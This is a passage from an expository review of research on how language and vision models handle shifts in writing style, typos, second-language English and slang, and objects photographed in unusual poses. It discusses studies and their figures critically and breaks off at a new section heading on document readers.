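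The templates also limit what the result can show. The clean and messy sets contain different sentences, and whoever writes a template decides whether a town stands alone or directly follows a street address. The detectors missed towns mainly in address strings, so part of the fall in F1 may depend on how many templates put a town right after an address. Because the 80 texts in a category come from eight templates, they are closer to eight independent observations than to 80. The fall in Qwen's F1 from 0.921 to 0.848 is good evidence that layout and spelling affect such detectors, but only a rough guide to how much F1 the detectors would lose on real messages.

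### Medical questions in different styles

When Miller and colleagues tested question-answering models on text from Reddit and Amazon instead of Wikipedia, topic and style changed together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the effects of the two separately.

The study examined linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that hold the model's intermediate results as it processes a text. The probes predicted whether a proposed answer to a medical question was correct, so that a hospital, for example, could catch an error before it reached anyone. The study therefore measures how well an error detector handles informal text, not how well the language model answers informal questions.

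Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on American medical licensing exams, and made two question-answer pairs from each, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers, giving 4,000 texts: textbook, clinical note, colloquial, and a patient writing in full sentences with everyday words. For example, the textbook phrase "most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure" becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in the colloquial version.

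They trained probes on 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four registers, using the hidden states of four models with two to eight billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

| Text used to train the probe | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
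| Patient only | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| All four registers | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.725 |

The probe trained on textbook questions lost 0.095 on average in the other three registers. It lost the most on clinical notes, which professionals write, and less on colloquial text with words like "lol". Clinical notes leave out words and abbreviate heavily, and they are the hardest of the four registers for a language model to predict. Mishra and colleagues measured this as perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text. It was 8.6 for textbook questions, 13.1 for the patient register, 51.6 for colloquial text and 62.0 for clinical notes, the same order as the probe's losses. Four registers are too few to establish a rule, but they show that "informal" writing varies considerably in difficulty.

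Training the probe on the same number of questions, spread evenly over the four registers, raised the average score on the three non-textbook registers from 0.685 to 0.718. This recovered about a third of the loss, but the score on textbook questions fell by 0.017. Mishra and colleagues also report a larger average gain, 0.061, from a comparison that uses the hidden states that worked best for textbook questions. The variety of registers may not have caused the improvement, since a probe trained only on the patient register averaged 0.728 over all four registers, compared with 0.729 for the mixed probe.

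Text rewritten by a language model may have features that real writing lacks, so Mishra and colleagues repeated the test in two ways. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 100 of the questions, the average loss was 0.079, close to the first result. They also collected 84 questions that people had posted on Reddit. The AUROC on those was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, similar to the scores on the rewritten patient and colloquial questions. For the two smaller Gemma models it was 0.606 and 0.542, the second little better than guessing. The Reddit questions differ from exam questions in more than style, so the smaller models' poor scores may have another cause.

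MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, caused the largest loss however Mishra and colleagues measured it. The probe lost 0.21 there, 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and only 0.031 on medical specialties missing from training. The losses from style and MMLU are closer than they appear, because they depend on where the probe is applied. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own hidden states, and a researcher has to choose one for the probe. The 0.095 loss from style comes from choosing the best layer separately for each register, while the 0.12 and 0.21 come from the layer that was best for textbook questions. With that layer, the loss from style rises to 0.160, more than the loss on MMLU. With the best layer chosen for each test set, the MMLU loss is about 0.11, roughly the same as for style.

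It is also unclear why MedMCQA is so difficult. Its questions are much shorter than MedQA's, so Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 of them into MedQA's style without changing the answers. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. It rose to 0.727 when Claude rewrote the answers as well. This suggests that the wording of the answers matters more than that of the questions, though the rewriting may also have added clues that gave away the wrong answers.

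Part of the loss across registers comes from the probe rather than the language model. On the two larger models, Mishra and colleagues got about the same accuracy without a probe by asking the model whether the answer was correct and recording the probability it gave to "Yes". This method lost 0.063 when the register changed, compared with 0.095 for the probe.

These tests did not include people, who might also judge a case differently when its style changes. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared models with 36 medical students. For the style test, they used 100 texts, half built from summaries of cancer patients and half from a Reddit forum. A small language model rewrote each text in two styles, one with added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", the other with added exclamations and words like "really". The students and four models (GPT-4, two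 Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model) then decided whether each patient should manage at home, come to a clinic, or have a test or referral.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes of style and of the patient's gender affected the models more than the students. Their evidence is that mutual information, a measure of how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the rewritten one, was higher for the students. But mutual information depends on how varied the decisions are as well as on how often they change. The models' decisions varied little, since they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests. A model can therefore score lower than a person even if its decisions are more consistent. For example, a model that recommends tests for 98% of patients and never changes a decision scores only 0.14 bits, while a clinician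 who recommends them for half of patients and changes one decision in ten after the rewriting scores 0.53.

Gourabathina and colleagues counted changed decisions, which is a clearer measure, in a second experiment that changed the format of the case and not its style. The result was the opposite. Students' recommendations changed more than the models' did when a conversation or summary generated by GPT-4 replaced the original case. With summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of these changes reflect disagreement between students.

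Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, ran a narrower test on eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments, sometimes positively ("Does this treatment work?") and sometimes negatively ("Does this treatment not work?"), in either technical or plain language. On the technical questions, two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, and answers to a positive and a negative version agreed 72.0% of the time. They found no significant evidence that plain language made the models more sensitive to this framing. That result may not extend to slang, and plain wording could still change the answers in other ways. Any test of restyled text could also mistake ordinary variation for an effect of style, since these models reached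 a different conclusion about a quarter of the time when the question had not changed.

### Typos, second-language English and slang

Most of the models in the studies above are small, and GPT-4, which is large, dates from 2023. Two other studies tested both small models and recent flagship ones, so their results can show whether the losses are smaller in larger models. The newest flagship in any study described here is GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

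People who write English as a second language also make typos, but researchers had usually tested the two separately. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested them together. They used one program to rewrite test questions in the English of beginners with eight first languages, including Arabic, French and Mandarin, and another to add the kind of typos that come from hitting neighbouring keys. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, with typos at the most severe of three levels and second-language scores averaged over the eight languages.

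| Model | Clean text | Severe typos | Second-language English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 80.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 77.3% | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 42.2% |

Typos had little effect on the larger models. GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points at the mildest level of typos and 1.8 at the middle level. With second-language English it lost 15.3 points, more than Qwen2.5-7B did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each of the four models lost about 19 to 22 points with second-language English. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, they lost 10 to 12 points with second-language English and only about three with typos.

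Surprisingly, a flagship model loses a lot on beginners' English but copes well with typos. One possible reason is that the rewriting removed information. The program writes for the lowest level of proficiency, with a small vocabulary, and a question about law or chemistry can depend on one technical term. The pattern of losses also suggests that the rewritten texts contributed to them. On all three tests, models from different companies lost the least on the French version, and their losses on the Arabic and Spanish versions were among the largest. Liu and colleagues report no scores from people on the rewritten questions, so it is uncertain how much of the 15-point loss reflects a weakness of the model.

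For most of the models, the combined loss on MMLU was close to the sum of the separate losses. GPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points from severe typos, 15.3 from second-language English, and 19.7 from both together, compared with a sum of 20.2. Liu and colleagues describe its combined loss as well below the sum, but their accuracy figures don't support this. Llama-3-8B is the exception, with separate losses that add up to almost 40 points and a combined loss of 27. Liu and colleagues suggest that once one kind of change has lowered accuracy enough, the other can lower it little further. An error in Llama's clean score, which is identical to Qwen's, would produce the same pattern.

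The results on open-ended tasks are less regular. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more from the combination than expected from the separate losses. On AlpacaFarm, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, severe typos lowered GPT-5.2's win rate only from 0.922 to 0.914. On IFEval, which checks by fixed rules whether an answer follows explicit instructions, they lowered its score from 0.784 to 0.529. An instruction can depend on an exact word or number, so a typo there may change what the instruction requires.

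Language models also grade text written by people or other models. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested what happens when that text is messy. They began with 3,822 answers to loaded questions. For example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A judge model decided whether each answer favoured the first person, the second person or neither. The researchers then added typos, informal spellings, missing punctuation or a combination of these to the answers, using fixed rules that don't change the content, and had the model judge them again. The table gives the results at the noise level they consider closest to real messages.

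| Judge | Verdicts changed, typos | Verdicts changed, combined noise | From neutral to favouring someone, typos | From favouring someone to neutral, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |

Typos made the two 8B models more likely to judge that an answer favoured someone. For Llama, the share of answers judged this way rose from about 45% to about 51%, although their content had not changed. An analyst who used this model to measure bias in forum posts would overestimate it, especially in posts with more spelling mistakes. The errors also varied by topic. Under combined noise, the four judges together changed their verdict from neutral to favouring someone 102 times on questions about religion and 101 times on disability, but only 39 times on gender.

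Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict requires the judge to weigh the whole passage, while a fragment containing a name can be enough for a verdict against someone. They call the effect fabricated bias, but their test doesn't show whether the newly chosen person is the one a stereotype would target. They also point out that a judge might be matching misspelled names to the options. The 3,822 answers came from 42 questions, and Llama's errors leaned the same way on 41 of them, so the effect does not depend on a few odd questions.

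The lean towards bias had almost disappeared in GPT-5.4, where the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant. Its verdicts changed about 2% of the time whatever kind of noise Ryu and colleagues added. They ran the other three judges with settings that always give the same output for the same input, so any change in those verdicts must come from the noise, but part of GPT-5.4's 2% may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small model released in June 2026, was slightly more stable than GPT-5.4, so model size isn't the only thing that affects stability.

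Regional slang is a harder case than misspelling, because a correctly spelled word can still be unfamiliar. In Indian English, to "prepone" a meeting is to move it earlier, and Australians say "far out" in surprise. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) began with 3,480 candidate terms from Indian and Australian English, and native speakers kept 377 of them. The researchers took an example of each term from Urban Dictionary, a user-written online dictionary, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,492 more passages. They then removed the slang term from each text and tested whether seven models could restore it.

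When a model could fill the gap with any term, it produced the right one only 2% of the time, or 4% when the prompt asked for slang from the right country. These figures are a weak measure of understanding because only the exact term counted, so a model that answered "wow" instead of "far out" scored nothing. Native speakers examined 120 of one model's worst answers and found that it had often captured the meaning or tone but used a term with no regional flavour.

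Choosing from four terms is a fairer test. The models were right 49% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored 54% on Indian terms and 44% on Australian ones. The three wrong options were random terms from the same variety, so many of them should have been easy to rule out. Dilsiz and colleagues did not run the same test with ordinary words removed, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the slang. Their models had between 110 million and eight billion parameters and ran in compressed form on a single personal computer, so we cannot infer from the scores how well a flagship model knows these terms.

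## Recognising objects in unusual poses

Image recognisers often mislabel familiar objects seen from unfamiliar angles, much as text classifiers have trouble with slang. The main measurements date from 2018 to 2025, and the earliest were made on networks that newer designs have since replaced.

Pose is how an object is turned, and viewpoint is where the camera is. If a photographer facing the front of a school bus tilts the camera sideways, the bus appears to lean, but the picture still shows the same windscreen and bumper. This is rotation in the image plane, and turning the printed photo has the same effect. If the bus turns a corner, its side comes into view and its front disappears. This is rotation out of the image plane. Walking round the bus changes the visible side in the same way, so studies of pose and studies of viewpoint largely measure the same thing.

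Software can make any number of training images by rotating a photograph within its plane, but a photograph of the front of a bus does not show the back. Training a recogniser on the back requires another photograph or a 3D model.

Three angles, yaw, pitch and roll, describe how an object is turned. The bus yaws when it turns a corner, pitches when its nose tilts on a steep hill, and rolls when it tips on to its side. To a camera facing the front of the bus, roll is a rotation in the image plane, while yaw and pitch are rotations out of it.

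### A search over six pose parameters

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested poses that would be hard to photograph, using a renderer, a program that computes the picture a camera would take of a digital 3D model. They tested Inception-v3, a network that scored 77.45% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They bought about 100 models of objects and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the network recognised well in ordinary views. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest included a traffic light and a park bench. They placed each object on a plain grey background so the network could not use the surroundings as a clue.

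Six numbers set an object's position and orientation in such a picture: its horizontal position, vertical position, depth, yaw, pitch and roll. The search repeatedly drew random values for all six, rendered the object and recorded the network's label. The angles could take any value in a full circle, and the object's centre had to stay within the frame. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of the sampled poses correctly. When Alcorn and colleagues showed each object upright from 36 ordinary views, the network labelled 83.23% of the renders correctly, so the rendering itself did not cause the failures. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference to the low accuracy on random poses.

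Alcorn and colleagues did not measure in how many of the sampled poses a person could recognise the object, and many would be difficult for anyone. The ordinary views placed the camera 4, 6 or 8 units from the object, while the search sampled depth evenly over a range of 28 units, so at least half of the poses put the object 14 or more units away. If the camera's angle of view was the same in both tests, an object at 14 units covers about a third of the area it covers at 8, and at 28 units about a twelfth. When the object is very close, the frame can cut off most of it even though its centre stays in view. The network's correct answers clustered among poses close to the camera, which suggests that distance explains part of the low score.

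The network would still look weak if many of the poses were unrecognisable. If people could identify only 40% of them, the network would have labelled at most about 8% of the recognisable poses correctly. If people could identify only 10%, it would have labelled at most about 31% correctly. The network's 3.09% accuracy across all poses therefore shows that it failed on many of them, but doesn't measure the gap between the network and a person.

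In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues changed one of the six numbers that describe a pose at a time. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had labelled correctly and tried 100 random new values for each number. The table gives medians across the objects.

| Number changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
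| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% change in apparent size |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The starting poses for these small turns came from the random search, so many were already strange. The network's median confidence in its correct answers was only 0.41, and a small turn can easily change an answer given with such low confidence. These small angles therefore don't show that an 8° tilt would make the network misidentify an ordinary front view of a bus.

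Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether other networks failed on the same pictures. They showed two other networks trained on ImageNet a selection of poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is less informative than it looks, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, and it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10.1% of the time. The result for YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs, is more informative. YOLOv3 mislabelled or missed 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, but only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

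Retraining helped mainly with the objects in the added data. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other 3D models from the same categories, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The added data had a single 3D model for each category, so AlexNet may have learned what one particular bus looks like from every side, but little about buses in general. Alcorn and colleagues leave open whether adding many more 3D models would help.

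Renders can differ from photographs, so they also collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. They then posed their 3D models to match. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs of unusual poses. These failures therefore occur with real objects, but the test can't show how common they are because it used only mislabelled photographs.

### Photographs with random angles and backgrounds

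ObjectNet is a large test set of real photographs, so it avoids the doubts about rendered images. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) describe it as having controls like those in a scientific experiment. In ordinary photographs, a teapot usually stands upright on a table or worktop, so a recogniser could score well by learning what kitchens look like. ObjectNet therefore randomises the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. Paid online workers took the pictures with a mobile app. The set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, and its licence forbids training models on it.

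Recognisers scored 40 to 45 points lower on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. That drop reflects the combined effect of every difference between the collections, so it can't be attributed to rotation alone. *ObjectNet*'s photographers were also limited to objects that were common indoors and easy to move.

Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that many of the photographs also contain several objects, whereas the networks had trained mostly on pictures of a single object and had to give one label for the whole scene. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images from the shared categories and ran six networks on only the boxed areas. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole pictures. For bananas, one of the easiest categories, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

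Borji could not reproduce the original scores because Barbu and colleagues had not yet released their code, and his scores on whole pictures were lower than theirs. Accuracy on the boxed objects was about 10 to 15 points higher than their published figures. He estimated that even a 30-point gain would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. Clutter therefore explains a good part of the drop, and the rest still mixes the effects of rotation and viewpoint with those of other difficulties, such as hands covering the object and dim light.

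Some of the pictures are also hard for people, and a few have wrong labels. Borji found a fan that was unrecognisable because it was spinning and a pet food container that he thought people could identify only by reading it. Barbu and colleagues estimated human performance at about 95% in a pilot study, which suggests that most pictures are fair. However, people in that study named the objects they saw in a scene, which is easier than choosing the one label the scorer expects.

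### Changing only the angle

Alcorn and colleagues varied distance and angle together, and ObjectNet varied the background as well. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, kept the size fixed and rotated each object about one axis at a time. They rendered 17 objects, including a fire engine, a tank and a rocking chair, each against two photographs of suitable surroundings and one plain grey background. They chose objects that a standard network labelled correctly more than 90% of the time within 10° of upright, so that any failure at larger angles would be due to the rotation. They tested 38 networks on 27,540 images of the objects rotated by 11° or more.

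Every network did worse on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and by 29.5 on average. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained on 300 million images with many artificially rotated and slanted copies, had the smallest drop. A smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many networks trained on less data. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. More data helped, but only with a large enough network and a suitable training method.

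For turns out of the image plane, accuracy was lowest at 90°, probably because a quarter turn can leave an object end-on to the camera. A long object such as a cannon then appears as a small disc, whereas after a half turn its outline is roughly the mirror image of the original. The best network labelled a cannon at 90° as a harp or a guillotine, and a tank as a shield. Some of its other errors were ones a person might make, such as mistaking a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when the head was hidden. Abbas and Deny judged these cases by eye and did not test people.

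Rotations within the image plane also caused errors and were only slightly less harmful for most networks. EfficientNet-L2 did very well when the whole picture was rotated, which its training had included, but less well when only the object was rotated and the background stayed level. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed level than when it rotated too, probably because they used it as a clue.

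Abbas and Deny also combined changes. Turning an object about all three axes at once cost a further 6 to 16.5 points, and resizing it as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

share correct when turned and resized = share correct when turned × share correct when resized

If a network labels 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized ones correctly, multiplying the two figures gives an expected accuracy of about 56% when both changes apply. This rule assumes that the two changes cause errors independently. It also counts twice the errors that the network makes even on plain upright pictures. If a network scores 90% on those pictures and neither change affects it, the rule gives 81% when the true figure is 90%. The rule should therefore work best for objects that the network recognises easily when upright. It also helps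 to explain the very low accuracy in the 2018 study, where the search changed distance, position and three angles together.

On real photographs the loss was much smaller. Abbas and Deny took 1,000 images from each of 10 categories in Common Objects in 3D, a collection that workers made by walking round everyday objects with a camera. They compared accuracy on these with accuracy on pictures of the same categories from ImageNetV2, which contains mostly ordinary views. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on the walk-round images. Moving from the original ImageNet to ImageNetV2, with no deliberate change of angle, had already lowered accuracy by 10.4 points. Four of the networks did almost as well on the walk-round images as on ImageNetV2.

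The two results are compatible. Somebody who walks round a chair films its back and sides but rarely its underside, so the collection contains fewer extreme angles than the renders do. As in the weighted sum for the message classifier, low accuracy on rare views barely lowers the average until those views become common. The 5.2-point figure applies to a person filming at a normal height. A camera on a drone or a robot arm could record many more of the poses that caused errors in the renders. The comparison between photographs is also less controlled than the rendered one, because the two sets of photographs show different objects.

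### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added the human baseline that the earlier studies lacked. They rendered 51 objects on a plain background in 180 random rotations each and used EfficientNet-L2 to sort the results. Of the final 147 images, 51 were upright, 51 were rotated but still labelled correctly by EfficientNet, and 45 were rotated and mislabelled. People and models chose between two labels for each image, so guessing scores 50%. The wrong label was usually EfficientNet's mistake or its second choice, which made it plausible.

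Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering coloured noise to interrupt further processing. Afterwards they answered the same questions with no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues also tested five networks that handle only images and several vision-language models, which take both pictures and text.

| Who or what was tested | Upright | Turned |
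|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best image-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of the five image-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
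| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised turned objects as well as upright ones. They and Gemini 1.5 Flash differed by about one image in 96, too little to rank one above the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only 1.4 points when the objects turned, while the other vision-language models lost between 14 and 46. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance on turned objects. This may be partly because Ollikka and colleagues counted any reply outside the two options as wrong, but the model did well on upright objects with the same instructions, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

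The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the 96 turned images because EfficientNet, a neural network, had failed on them, and networks tend to fail on similar pictures. The five image-only networks averaged 80.0% on the turned images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups to match gives the networks an average of 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or about 76%. This rough correction still leaves them more than 20 points behind people. On the images EfficientNet got right, people scored nearly 100%, while SWAG, the best of the five networks, scored 82%.

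The five networks also scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects turned by no more than 10°. The synthetic pictures were therefore not a problem in themselves, and a small tilt from upright did little harm. This supports reading the 8° and 10° figures from 2018 cautiously, because those rotations started from poses that were already odd.

The short viewing times lowered people's scores mostly on turned objects. At 150 milliseconds, people lost about 10 points on turned objects but were as accurate as ever on upright ones. At 40 milliseconds, their score on turned objects was close to that of the image-only networks. People seem to need extra processing to recognise an object from a strange angle, and the noise cut this short. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may be gathering evidence over time or passing signals back and forth between its visual areas. The image-only networks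 process every picture in the same fixed number of steps, however difficult it is.

Similar scores do not imply similar methods, so Ollikka and colleagues compared the errors themselves. They measured how often two participants, human or machine, were both right or both wrong on the same image, and corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

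Two participants who each get 70% right would agree on 58% of images by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agree on 79%, halfway between chance and full agreement, their error consistency is 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. The networks labelled a turned stretcher "matchstick", probably because of its thin legs, while people recognised its overall shape. A jellyfish that looked like a lampshade fooled most people at 40 milliseconds but none of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, though they did not vary the two separately.

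It is not clear why Gemini did so well. A vision-language model receives the two labels along with the picture and could check each label against the picture, as a person with time to think might. But the other large models received the labels too and did much worse, so having the labels is not enough. Ollikka and colleagues also mention that Gemini's training data may have been different.

### Views that hide the shape

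Recognition can also fail because the view hides what the object looks like. A framed painting seen exactly edge-on is a thin line, and nobody could say what it shows. Researchers call this an accidental viewpoint, meaning that the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its 3D shape. Tests need to separate these views from ones that are merely rare in the training data, because only failures on the rare ones show a weakness in the model.

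Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tried to separate accidental views from rare ones automatically. They studied nine image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. They compared each view's features with those of views from slightly different angles, and called the view unstable if the average difference was large. A clustering program then split the unstable views into two groups. On inspection, one group contained mostly accidental views and the other mostly rare ones. The pictures came from a catalogue of 8,200 rendered household products, each shown from 72 angles, and from Common Objects in 3D.

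Michalkiewicz and colleagues then tested how well objects could be recognised from the features. CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, can compare a picture with category names directly. For the other encoders, they trained a simple classifier on the features, and they trained one for CLIP as well.

| Test | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with category names, catalogue (right name among the top five) | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
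| CLIP with category names, Common Objects in 3D | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier, catalogue | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| ConvNeXt with a trained classifier, catalogue | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier, Common Objects in 3D | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP with a trained classifier, Common Objects in 3D | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

Accidental views were the hardest in every test, as expected if the picture lacks the necessary information. CLIP's jump from 3.0% to 63.2% on the catalogue may partly reflect a shortcut, because flat objects such as wall art probably supply many of the accidental views, and a trained classifier could learn to answer "wall art" whenever it sees a thin line. The loss on rare views is better evidence of a weakness. It ranged from 4 to 19 points among the nine encoders on the catalogue and from under 1 to about 22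 on Common Objects in 3D.

Two encoders' lists of accidental views overlapped moderately, by 0.52 on average, while their lists of rare views overlapped by only 0.12, measured as the number of views on both lists divided by the number on either. Geometry determines which views are accidental, but which views are rare depends on each encoder's training, so replacing one encoder with another may also change which angles are difficult. The encoders matched a human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental only 78.3% of the time, so some views classified as rare may have been hard for people too.

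*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found a similar decline when image encoders had to mark out the objects in a scene. They usually did worse as the camera moved further from the reference views.

### Telling which way a picture is turned

Some strong models still struggle to notice that a sofa is sideways, which is a different ability from recognising the sofa. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked vision-language models to choose the right angle. Random guessing scores 25%. The figures below come from a set of 50 photographs.

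| Who or what was tested | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The models recognised upright pictures and usually recognised upside-down ones, but they confused the two sideways positions. On a larger set of 300 photographs, each tested three times at each rotation, GPT-4o answered 270° in 459 of the 900 trials with pictures turned by 90°, and 90° in 424 of the 900 trials with pictures turned by 270°. It could evidently tell that a picture was on its side but not which way it had been turned.

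The human scores are somewhat inflated, because Niu and colleagues dropped any photograph that at least two of their three human evaluators got wrong. They needed this filter to remove pictures with no clear upright position, such as a tabletop seen from above. The models got too many of the remaining pictures wrong for the filter to explain the gap between their scores and the human ones.

Niu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from near zero to about 80%, but it still confused the two sideways orientations. It alternated between the two answers, improving on one as it got worse on the other.

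In another method, Niu and colleagues turned each test picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked the models how far each version was turned, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the majority. One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o handles both positions well. Its accuracy on pictures turned by 270° rose from 21% to 86%. But the method needs four queries per picture and works only if the picture has been turned by one of the four known angles.

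RotBench doesn't test whether models can name objects, so a model can score low on it and still recognise objects very well. A model might even label a sofa correctly at every angle by discarding information about the angle. The benchmark shows that current training methods can leave models with weak spatial judgement, which matters when a program has to act on an object's position.

### Models from 2026

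No published study appears to have tested models released in 2026 on naming objects in unusual poses, so the newest direct evidence is the 2024 comparison, whose leading models are now old. Later models may well do better, since Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on that test, but 96 images of isolated, rotated objects are weak evidence that they would do as well on cluttered photographs.

Results on related tasks suggest that models are improving. *VISTA* (2026) gave two models six or more pictures of a household appliance or one of its parts and asked which side was the front. GPT-5.4 was right in 92.65% of 68 cases, compared with 55.88% for GPT-4o, from 2024. The two were closer at finding the top, with 95.59% and 91.18% respectively. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which covers 55 benchmarks, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, but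 that visual and spatial reasoning remain less consistent across leading models than basic perception.

Other 2026 results are less encouraging, although they mostly concern smaller models. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found that most vision-language models were worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the pictures came from different camera positions. The drop was largest for small and medium-sized models.

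*Ultimate3D* (2026) reports that models from several families, old and new, were poor at judging which way an object faced and where the camera stood. Training on synthetic pictures made for the purpose raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-13B, a mid-sized open model, from 16.1% to 72.4% on orientation and from 30.7% to 72.3% on viewpoint. Some of the gain came from teaching models to answer in the required format, so the low starting scores partly reflect badly formatted answers. The improvement was measured on the study's own benchmark. Results on objects and pictures from other sources would be useful, because AlexNet, after retraining in 2018, failed almost completely on unfamiliar 3D models.

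## Camera position in document reading and robot control

The image recognisers in the last section only had to name an object, but programs that read photographed documents or steer robot arms also need to locate things in the picture. Researchers have measured how an unfamiliar camera angle affects both kinds of program and compared its effect with that of poor lighting and other changes.

### How a tilted page breaks a document reader

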